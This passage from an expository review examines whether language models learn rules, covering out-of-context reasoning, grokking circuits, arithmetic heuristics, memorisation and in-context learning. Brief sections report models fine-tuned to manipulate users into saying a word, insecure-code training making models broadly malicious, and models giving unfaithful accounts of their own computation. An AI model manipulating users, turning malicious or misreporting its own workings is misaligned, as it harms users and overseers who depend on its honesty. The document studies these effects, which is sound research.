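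A model might also sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training. To allow for this, Treutlein and colleagues kept the target definition fixed and asked about the names of other functions. A model that always gives one of the 19 definitions but ignores the name will score 1/19 on average, or about 5%. A model that often gives irrelevant answers will score even lower, so this baseline is sometimes too easy to beat.

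The model could also work backwards from an output to an input, which is surprising given the reversal curse, since the training examples always put the input first. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the curse affects arbitrary pairings, such as a composer and a title, and that the model had already learned to invert simple functions in pre-training. If so, its ability to invert these functions is evidence against lookup, because a table learned in one direction would be of little use in the other.

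The results for compositions, such as f(g(5)), are weaker. Treutlein and colleagues included compositions, sums and differences in the training examples for eight of the functions, because the task was otherwise too hard. They then tested the model on the functions it had seen only as inputs and outputs, and it beat the baseline by 6% on compositions and by 20% on sums and differences.

The model failed completely to define some functions. For x + 5 it often gave x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. It also struggled with functions that multiply and then add. Some names beginning with "py" led it to print the label that Python gives a function in memory instead of a definition. In another experiment, with constants of up to about 1,000, the model correctly defined x + 883, so unusual constants were not the problem.

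### Clues that only work in large numbers

The Coins task shows that a model can combine information from many examples. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% accuracy, takes at least 122 flips. All the models preferred the answer "80%", whichever coin they had seen, so their answers were often wrong. But those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, which means the weights held information about the coin. Treutlein and colleagues could use the strength of this preference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly by coin.

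The Mixture of Functions task gave the model no name to associate with what it learned. The training examples came from two functions in a list of five, and the model later had to identify both. It did poorly, but better than the baseline.

Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. This worked less well on all five tasks and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden information during training, because a model that can't infer it from 200 examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it by recalling examples from its weights while answering. This is a reasonable argument about when the inference happens, but the results are a poor guide to what models can learn from a prompt, since fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the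 models could not write out any reasoning steps.

### A new label for an old concept

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, found these results unsurprising. In an online discussion of the experiments, he used the function x − 176 as an example. Byrnes argued that GPT-4 can answer questions about x − 176, so something inside it must already represent that function. It can also put the function into words, because doing so helps it predict computer code and mathematics homework. Only the link from "f" to x − 176 is missing. At first, "f" faintly activates this concept and many others. Each training step then strengthens the link that improves the predictions, until "f" strongly activates x − 176 and the model can define or invert the function with abilities it already had. Byrnes therefore thinks "reasoning" is a dubious word for this, unless we say that a model reasons every time it produces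 a token.

He doesn't assume that the model has seen x − 176 before, because a model can represent new combinations of familiar ideas, such as his example of Gandalf as a Martian pirate. This makes his account hard to refute, since any rule a model can state is one it can represent. The model still learns a rule in one sense, because gradient descent uses the examples to select the right function from a vast number of candidates. A person who works out that a machine adds 14 also relies on a concept of addition they already had. But the model doesn't pass from premises to a conclusion when gradient descent selects the function, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not call this inference either.

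Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested an account much like this on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal state at one layer wherever the code name appeared. With the right vector, the model could answer questions about the function 3x + 2 and, to some extent, about a hidden city, Tokyo. Adding a fixed list of numbers can't multiply an input by 3, so the network must already have been able to do that, which is good evidence for Byrnes's view.

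The link is less simple than his description suggests, though. The obvious vector for a hidden London is the difference between the network's internal states for "London" and for "City 12345". In early layers this vector works too, but training found vectors that pointed in quite different directions from the obvious ones, and repeated runs on the same function produced vectors with little in common. So there may be many ways to make a network treat a code name as London.

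Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning one layer often worked on the Functions and Locations questions, while fine-tuning every layer almost never did. They suspect that fine-tuning every layer overfitted the training examples. If so, a network with enough trainable weights can learn the examples without linking the name to any concept it can describe. The co-occurrence theorem of Huang and colleagues suggests that training might also fill in City 50337's missing facts from those of a city with similar distances.

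### Whether predictions and definitions share a rule

One of the researchers on the original experiments agreed that Byrnes's account could explain the results, but replied that models learn to predict the training examples far more reliably than they learn to state the rule behind them. If fine-tuning only had to link "f" to a concept that the model can both use and describe, we would expect the two abilities to develop together.

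Another participant asked whether a model that learns the wrong function also gives that function as its definition. Suppose the function is 1.75x but the model has learned 2x. It should then define the function as 2x and, for an input of 120, predict 240 instead of 210.

A member of the team checked this on the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. For each model and function, they compared how accurate the predictions were outside the training range with how often the model defined the function correctly. The correlation was about 0.16, so either one explains less than 3% of the variation in the other. They then looked at a model that had learned 1.75x. Its predictions were good inside the training range and right 82% of the time outside it, but went wrong below the range. Its definitions included 2x, 3.5x and 15.72x, and none of the definitions the researcher listed was correct. The predictions fitted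 the true function much better than they fitted the model's own definitions.

This model therefore did not use the rule it stated to make its predictions. It may have calculated outputs some other way, perhaps one that worked only near the training range, and had a separate, vague idea of what kind of function it was. The correlation suggests that this is common, but it could have other explanations. If most of the models predicted almost perfectly outside the range, their accuracy would vary too little for the quality of their definitions to track it. A model might also use the rule it is trying to state but write it down wrongly, as with the names that begin with "py". The researcher warned that predictions and definitions might be more closely connected for other functions.

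The Locations results show a similar gap. GPT-3.5 could often name the hidden city, but its distance estimates were less accurate for places less than 2,000 km away. A person who knows that City 50337 is Paris also knows that it is close to London. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble giving short distances because most distances in the training examples were long. One would expect this if the model estimated distances from a pattern in those examples rather than from its knowledge of Paris.

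### Models that describe their own habits

The hidden rule can also describe the model's own behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing it, and found that the models could then describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with a very small change to the weights of a single layer. A model trained on risky choices described itself correctly in every answer, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 85% of answers. Models trained to trick a user into saying a particular word described this correctly in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and in 56% when it was "spring".

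A single steering vector worked about as well as the change to the weights. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier steering-vector result for risky choices as a sign that models know their own tendencies partly by introspection. A simpler explanation is that the vector promotes caution in general, which would affect both the gambles a model picks and the adjectives it picks for itself, without the model having to examine its own choices. When Wang and colleagues examined a vector from a model trained to play safe, the words it favoured most included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce".

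Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and that neither produced good self-descriptions in the other task. This fits better with the idea that training selects a separate existing concept each time than with a general ability to look inward, although such an ability could use a different vector for each habit.

The concept "risky" is too coarse for an experiment by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height. The weights determined every choice:

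score of an option = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here, a₁ to a₅ are the option's features on a common scale, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the higher score. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then asked the models how much importance they gave each feature.

The weights GPT-4o reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights that best explained its choices, and GPT-4o mini's correlated at 0.50. Before fine-tuning, the same models' correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. No ready-made concept contains Macbeth's five weights, so the models must have learned something about each feature separately, perhaps by linking "Macbeth" and "high ceilings" to existing ideas of strong or weak liking. This is closer to learning a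 new rule than anything in the risk experiment, but the models stated the rule only roughly. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, and they note that training on the choices may just have created a tendency to give matching reports.

Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for decision-makers whose weights had not appeared in that training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a similar method for many kinds of habit and concludes that it brings out an ability the models already have. But models with none of the habits used in training often reported having one. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, roughly halved the rate of such false reports and detected all seven behaviours they had implanted.

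Models' reports of their ordinary choices are not fully reliable either. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the feature a model names as decisive with the one that best predicts its choices. When the two differed, removing the predictive feature usually had a larger effect than removing the named one. In these cases, the models stated one rule but acted more on another, as the model with 1.75x did. Models also misdescribe how they do arithmetic.

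### From behaviour back to its explanation

Inferring last night's rain from wet streets, the reverse of Boghossian's example, is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can do this with facts from their training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots talking. The models then saw a conversation in which their own earlier answers followed one of these patterns, and had to give their own name.

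GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more answers in German. It did so 49% of the time without any earlier answers, so it already strongly favored that name. It failed with Albatross and Axolotl, and was less likely to call itself Axolotl after answers full of vowels. GPT-4o mini failed with all three names.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words that began with vowels. A copy that had first been trained on the descriptions of the chatbots reached 50% after four rounds, while a copy that had not took all seven, so the description evidently helped it learn the behaviour. The first copy also called itself Axolotl more often for a while, but by the sixth round it did so less than at the start, possibly because later training had overwritten what it had learned earlier.

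Imran and colleagues propose two explanations. The model may first work out a description, "answers in German", and then recall which chatbot it describes. Or training may have placed "Pangolin" and "answers in German" so close together in the network that German text activates both. They note that only a model that works in steps should be able to identify which chatbot would not have given these answers, or whether its own name is that of an amphibian. They did not run these tests, and until somebody does, association is enough to explain the one success, in which the model selected one of three names it had recently learned.

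### Wide effects of narrow training

Training a model on one narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour well outside that task. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) summarises two cases from Betley and colleagues. Models trained to write insecure code became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

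These cases recall Goodman's puzzle. "Use old names for birds" and "act like a person of the nineteenth century" fit the training examples equally well, and the model adopted the wider rule. It seems to have selected a kind of speaker it knew from pre-training, along with everything else such a speaker would say, instead of learning a new, narrower rule about birds. This would also explain the insecure code case if training activated the concept of somebody who means harm.

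Terry's own experiment is a counterexample to the idea that narrow training generally works this way, because the associations of the training text did not predict the side effects. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples in which it named a favourite sports team from the American South, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. He predicted that the first copy would become more conservative and the second more liberal, and registered nine political questions in advance.

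Both copies changed in much the same way, without a clear lean to either side. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both copies occasionally rated theirs at 1. They also often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave 5. When Terry asked them to explain such answers, they defended the number in some replies but contradicted it or made no sense in others.

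Terry suggests that fine-tuning may have taught the copies to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or may just have made them less coherent. In either case, they did not learn a rule that links regions with politics or take on the character of a Southern or coastal fan. A third copy, trained to name favourite colours, would help to separate these possibilities. If its political answers changed in the same way, the teams would not have caused the change.

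## Arithmetic and chained facts inside the network

The model that had learned 1.75x predicted the function's outputs fairly well but described the function wrongly, so a model's descriptions are a poor guide to how it calculates. Researchers can also examine the network itself, by studying its weights and changing the activity of its neurons to see how the answer changes. Arithmetic suits this work because we know what to look for. A network that adds correctly might use a table of sums, a collection of partial rules, or an algorithm, a fixed series of steps that works for every pair of numbers.

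### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of an algorithm inside a network. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit called the modulus. With a modulus of 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 is 2 more than 5. Their modulus was 113, which allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 different addition problems. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest.

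The network quickly learned all the training sums but did badly on the held-out ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to almost 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. The method is easiest to follow with a modulus of 5, where the numbers 0 to 4 sit around a circle, 72° apart. The number 3 is then at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Adding these angles gives 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2.

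The network has to turn this position into a score for every possible answer c. It does so with a cosine:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here, a and b are the numbers to be added and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer always scores 1. The network does this on several circles with different values of w and adds up the scores. For 3 + 4 with a modulus of 5, two circles give these results:

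| Answer c | Circle with w = 72° | Circle with w = 144° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Only the right answer gets a high score on both circles. With a modulus of 113, one circle would hardly be enough. Neighbouring numbers can be as little as 3.2° apart, and the answer next to the right one would then score 0.998. The network used five circles, on which w was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times this angle. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answers next to it about −2.

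The network doesn't store the angles themselves. For each number and each circle, it stores a cosine and a sine, and it combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For 3 and 4 on the first circle, this gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144°. A similar identity gives the sine, and another brings in c.

We can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network proves little. But Nanda and colleagues found that five frequencies accounted for almost everything the network did. Removing any one of them from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. They also measured how the neurons combined the two inputs. For one frequency, the result was 44.8 times the product of the cosines minus 44.8 times the product of the sines.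 The identity for the cosine of a sum requires these equal weights.

This network has a rule by most of the standards that philosophers and psychologists have proposed. It correctly computes sums that were not in its training data, and it needs only ten stored numbers for each of its 113 inputs instead of an answer for each of 12,769 sums. But the rule is narrow, because the network has no input for 114 or larger numbers.

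*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks without attention that learn modular addition without these identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the circle method outside text, in a network that receives the numbers as pictures and generates a picture of the answer.

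### Before the jump

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been building its algorithm for a long time before grokking, even though grokking looks sudden. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training sums. This would barely raise the loss if the network relied on memorised answers, but would raise it a lot if the network relied on the circles.

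The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, its loss on both the training and held-out sums stayed roughly the same, but it relied more and more on the circles, even for sums it had already memorised. Held-out accuracy jumped only after that, as the network lost its remaining memorised answers, which had been masking an algorithm it had already learned. A network that does poorly on held-out cases may therefore still contain a rule.

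The switch depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circles do the same job as the memorised answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, the loss on training and held-out sums fell together, so there was no delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises, and assumes that only these two matter for modular addition. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the idea that a network whose design leaves less room for memorising should skip the memorisation stage.

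### A hole in the addition table

In these experiments, the held-out sums were scattered among the training sums, which Hu and colleagues thought made the test too easy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of these sums, it got all the others right. But a random selection leaves almost every held-out sum with close neighbours in the training set. The chance that all eight sums around a given one are also held out is about 0.3⁸, or less than 1 in 10,000.

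Hu and colleagues then removed a square of neighbouring sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. This took out 21 × 21 = 441 of the 10,000 sums and left more than 95% for training. GPT-2 could still do the sums near the edge of the square but failed on those in the middle. The same thing happened when they moved the square, when they used numbers up to 499 with a larger square, and when they repeated some training sums so that every number appeared equally often. The failures disappeared only when they made the square about half as wide, so that every sum in it was close to a training case.

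Larger models gave mixed results. Hu and colleagues tested them on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, because the models had probably seen much less of it. Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch, got 92% of randomly held-out sums right but only 30.2% of those in the square. With a larger table, it got all the randomly held-out sums right but still failed on much of the square. For example, it answered 500 for 400 + 400, although it had correctly added 400 and 388, the number just before 400 in base 9, to get 788. Neither sum involves carrying, so a model that used one rule for adding digits in every column should have got both right.

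The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B had no clear hole, although one appeared when letters replaced the digits. It also got only 51% of six-digit sums right, which had longer numbers than those in its training. GPT-3.5 got 97.5% of the sums in a much larger square right, compared with 99.98% of randomly held-out ones. Hu and colleagues interpret this small gap as a sign that GPT-3.5 still relies on similar cases. But the centre of the square was about 150 away from the nearest training sum in either number, and without training GPT-3.5 could do only about 9% of three-digit sums in base 9. Blending the answers to nearby sums seems unlikely to produce a score of 97.5%, so a rule with occasional mistakes is probably the better explanation.

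### What a hole shows

Hu and colleagues also removed a square in a grokking experiment, using a modulus of 59 and a one-layer transformer. They trained five networks on about 92% of the sums, and all five had holes. When trained on a random 80% of the sums, the same kind of network reached 100% accuracy.

This doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues, who found the algorithm in the weights of a network trained on sums from the whole table. Hu and colleagues trained new networks each time they removed a square, so a hole in those networks doesn't show that a network trained on sums from the whole table lacks the algorithm. It does show that gradient descent may need examples from every part of the table before it finds a rule that covers all of it. People need far less, since a child who has learned column addition doesn't need separate practice with numbers in the forties and fifties.

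One possible explanation is that the networks learned the rule only locally. A transformer's neurons have no built-in way to multiply two cosines, so they have to approximate the product, and training corrects the approximation only at the training sums. A network could then follow the algorithm everywhere except in the square.

However, numbers that are far apart can be neighbours on a circle. On one of the circles that Nanda and colleagues found, 10 and 52 are next to each other, because the 42 steps between them make 13 full turns and 3.2° more. A network that had built such circles could have filled the hole using similar cases from far outside the square. So it seems more likely that the networks with holes had not finished building their circles, although nobody can tell without looking at their weights.

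The same point affects how we interpret a table without a hole. The test assumes that the network treats sums with similar numbers as similar, and Hu and colleagues concede that pretrained Llama-2-7B may have relied on other cases that they did not remove. So although a hole is good evidence that a network depends on the missing cases, the lack of a hole is weaker evidence that it has learned a rule.

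Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out each column of a sum before giving the answer. Most of the hole then disappeared, leaving two triangles in which almost every answer was wrong. The model could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. Adding 47 and 48 requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was inside the square. In general, the model succeeded if each step had appeared in training and failed otherwise.

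GPT-2 seems to have learned the column addition taught in school, but without a few of the 200 one-step facts it needs, which the square had removed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model was still reciting what it had seen, but column addition counts as a rule by their own standard. The model lacked the more basic rule that adding 1 gives the next number, from which it could have worked out that 4 + 4 + 1 is one more than 4 + 4.

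### Writing out the rule

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues tried giving models the rule itself. Their prompt contained a short computer program for adding two numbers digit by digit, and they fine-tuned the models to copy each line of the program before executing it and to track the digits and the carry. The training sums had between one and five digits. GPT-3.5 was trained on only 100 of them and still got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. Llama-2-7B needed at least 150,000 examples and reached about 90% on nine-digit sums. When it wrote out the columns without the program, it scored less than 40%.

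Most of the remaining mistakes were slips. The models chose the right line of the program every time, but occasionally removed two digits from the end of a number instead of one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably call this a performance error, since the model had the right procedure but failed to carry out one of its operations. These slips became more common as the numbers got longer.

Removing the program from the prompt made little difference as long as the model still wrote out each line as it used it, so fine-tuning must have stored the program in the weights. Accuracy fell most when the model no longer wrote out the lines. The experiment shows that a model can follow a rule supplied by the researchers on numbers longer than any in its training, but it is not evidence that the model can discover the rule from examples.

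### Many partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text and often answer without writing any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including two sizes of Llama 3, answer problems such as 226 − 68 this way.

To find the relevant parts of the network, the researchers recorded one component's activity while the model solved a problem such as 21 + 17. They then copied that activity into the same component while the model worked on 226 − 68. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the first problem's answer, 38, more likely, the component mattered. In the smaller Llama 3, a few attention heads brought the two numbers together, and the later layers turned them into an answer. About 200 neurons in each of those later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to get most problems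 right.

Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when both numbers are odd. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them make the right number more likely. Suppose one neuron does this for the numbers from 150 to 180, another for those ending in 8, and a third for those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 is made more likely by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

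They tested the idea by turning neurons off. Turning off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Turning off neurons that matched a particular problem in several ways did much more damage than turning off the same number of others. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, so a lack of them did not cause the mistakes. But those neurons gave the right answer less support in total.

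These heuristics are more general than a lookup table, because a single neuron helps with thousands of problems, but less general than column addition, because a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the answer is 15,800. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of one model saved throughout its training and found the same kind of heuristics in each. They saw no sign of an earlier method that the model later abandoned, or of a switch from memorising to an algorithm like the one that occurs in grokking.

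Heuristics and the circle method are similar in two ways. In Nanda and colleagues' network, too, no single circle determines the answer, and the network picks the right number because that number scores well on all of them. A neuron that supports every number ending in 8 also follows a wave, which repeats every ten numbers. Zhou and colleagues have found such waves in pretrained language models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models use trigonometry to add. Nikankin and colleagues reply that the waves are only part of the mechanism. Deciding between these views requires measuring how much of a model's accuracy the waves explain on their own, as Nanda and colleagues did for their network.

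The heuristics may also depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. All four models encode a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that encode each digit as a separate token might add differently.

### An addition in Claude

Anthropic has studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it released in 2024, does addition. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using features, which are components that are easier to interpret. They can then trace which features contribute to an answer. Because the imitation is imperfect, the traces are hypotheses, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model.

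*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the paper, the model does not add by a standard algorithm. One of its features becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The feature works like a table entry that can be reused for many sums, including 36 + 59 and 1,246 + 309. A hundred such entries would give the last digit of every sum, but other parts of the network have to supply the size of the answer.

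When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the method taught in schools, with carrying, but the traces did not show that method. Its training data presumably includes many human explanations of column addition, so it could have given this answer without any knowledge of its own workings. The model that learned 1.75x also stated a different rule from the one it used. Anthropic compares this limit on self-knowledge to people not knowing in detail how their own brains work.

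### Removing what a model has memorised

If a language model relied on memorised sums, removing memorised material from its weights should damage its arithmetic. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on OLMo-2, a model whose training text is public.

Merullo and colleagues' method relies on curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change is enough to stop the model reciting it correctly. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the high values almost vanished when the researchers averaged the curvature over about 20 million tokens of text. The average stayed high in directions that many texts share. Removing the flattest directions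 should therefore erase memorised passages and preserve shared abilities.

They did this in three of the later layers. Before the change, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards, it could complete 3.4%. Its predictions of ordinary text became somewhat worse, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

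| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that depends on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. In one problem, the task was to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The altered model wrote exactly the same steps as the original, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave 220 instead of 260. It could still work out which numbers to add but had partly lost the ability to add them. On another test, its score on mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed about the same.

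The method removes whatever the model uses for only a few texts, which could include a genuine algorithm as well as memorised sums. A model with a perfect mechanism for column addition would need it for only a small fraction of its training text, so the average curvature of those weights might well be low. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention the trigonometric account of addition as a possible example of such a precise structure. Their experiment shows that arithmetic depends on specialised parts of the network that logical reasoning does not need, but it does not show whether those parts contain a table, heuristics or an algorithm.

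Facts varied in the same way. The model's accuracy barely fell on common facts, such as the largest city in a country, but it fell by 78% on the heads of companies, which were among the rarest facts in the test. Frequent use seems to move a fact into directions that the network shares across many texts, so even facts that can't be derived from a rule may be stored in different ways.

### Exceptions built on the rule

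Merullo and colleagues also tried their method on networks that classify images. They had given 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. After they removed the flat directions, the share of these images for which the network gave the memorised label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network could already recognise these images, but the memorised labels had hidden this ability, much as memorised sums hid the algorithm in the grokking network.

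*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models store such exceptions. The researchers trained models on four-digit sums, some of which had wrong answers. For example, the training set might give 7,000 as the answer to 1,234 + 4,321. Du and colleagues found that the models still worked out the intermediate results of the correct calculation, rather than just recognising the sum and returning the wrong answer. Interfering with this calculation also made the models worse at recalling the wrong answers.

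The models spread each memorised wrong answer over many parts of the network, combining information from the numbers in the sum with intermediate results, rather than storing it in a separate table. Some neurons that normally followed a heuristic had slightly changed their pattern to fit a wrong answer. These small changes could explain why memorising errors often does little harm to a model's performance on other sums.

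This complicates the distinction between lookup and calculation. Block's machine can give a stored reply without understanding the question, but these models depend on machinery for calculating the correct answer even when they recall a memorised one. The kernel machine of Farné and colleagues also handled exceptions with small local corrections to a general rule, although its measure of similarity was fixed. So we can't infer from a memorised answer that a model has no rule for that kind of question.

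### Facts in a chain

Some questions about facts also need an intermediate result. To say what language Karim speaks, a model has to get from Osaka to Japan and from Japan to Japanese, which researchers call two-hop reasoning. If the model doesn't write out the steps, it has to do both within the network. Information passes through the layers in order, so when computing a single word, the model has to reach Japan in an earlier layer than Japanese. Column addition has the same kind of dependence, since we can't finish the tens before we know the carry from the units.

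Comparing two facts should be easier than chaining them. To decide whether Karim is older than Noor, a model can look up both ages at the same time because neither depends on the other. Feng and colleagues found that in a chain, the layer that stores a fact determines which step can use it. The model may therefore need a second copy of the fact in a late layer, and training is unlikely to put one there unless the fact has already been useful as a second step. So a network might have a general procedure for chaining facts and still fail with a fact that appeared only on its own in training.

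The BERT model of Kassner and colleagues completed most of its held-out chains only when it had similar cases to draw on. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result from Dziri and colleagues, who found that models solved multi-step problems by matching combinations of steps seen in training. They also cite Hou and colleagues, who concluded from attention patterns that transformers do work through a problem as a tree of steps. These findings are compatible if models do carry out the steps, but only steps they were trained on, as GPT-2 did with its columns.

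Du and colleagues offer more direct evidence that models find the intermediate result. Their second task was two-hop reasoning about relations, again with some wrong answers in the training set. Even when a model gave a memorised wrong answer, it first computed the intermediate step that would have led to the right one. A model that had only linked each question to its answer would not need that step, so the result rules out direct lookup, but the model could still be chaining two associations.

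Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, try to separate recalling facts from reasoning with them. They looked for parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in one task than in the other, and disabled them. Disabling the recall parts reduced accuracy on factual questions by about 15%, and disabling the reasoning parts reduced accuracy on reasoning by about 14%. Each barely affected the other task.

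There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a change of 15% is four or five answers. Fartale and colleagues also say that recall takes place mainly in early layers and reasoning in later ones, but two of the three layers they consistently linked to reasoning were near the very start of the network. The task also didn't require the model to chain facts from memory. One reasoning question told the model that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and then asked which continent Paris is in. The model could read both facts in the prompt, or ignore them and recall that Paris is in Europe.

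## Rules worked out from the prompt and in written steps

A model can also work out a rule from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Its weights stay fixed during this, so the trained network must already contain some procedure for learning from what it reads.

### Choosing among familiar tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this procedure to the long documents in the training text. A document usually keeps to one subject and one form. A short biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A model that recognises the form from the first few sentences will predict the rest better, so training reinforces this ability. Xie and colleagues call what a document's sentences have in common its concept. When a user supplies a list of examples,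 the model infers the concept behind the list as it would for any document. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

In their theory, the model acts like Tenenbaum's Bayesian learner and weights each concept's prediction by how probable the concept is, given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

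Suppose a prompt begins "Paris: French" and ends "Lima:", and the model has only two concepts for the list. It may give each city's main language or its people's nationality. "French" fits both concepts, so it doesn't distinguish them. Say the model starts with a probability of 0.3 for languages and 0.7 for nationalities. The next example is "Vienna: German". Under the language concept, "German" has a probability of 0.9. Under the nationality concept, the likely answer is "Austrian", and "German" has a probability of only 0.05. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for languages and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for nationalities. The probability of languages is now 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89.

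For Lima, let each concept give 0.9 to its own answer and 0.02 to the other's. "Cairo: Arabic" has the same effect on the odds as the Vienna example:

| Examples so far | Probability of languages | "Lima: Spanish" | "Lima: Peruvian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Paris, Vienna | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Paris, Vienna, Cairo | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

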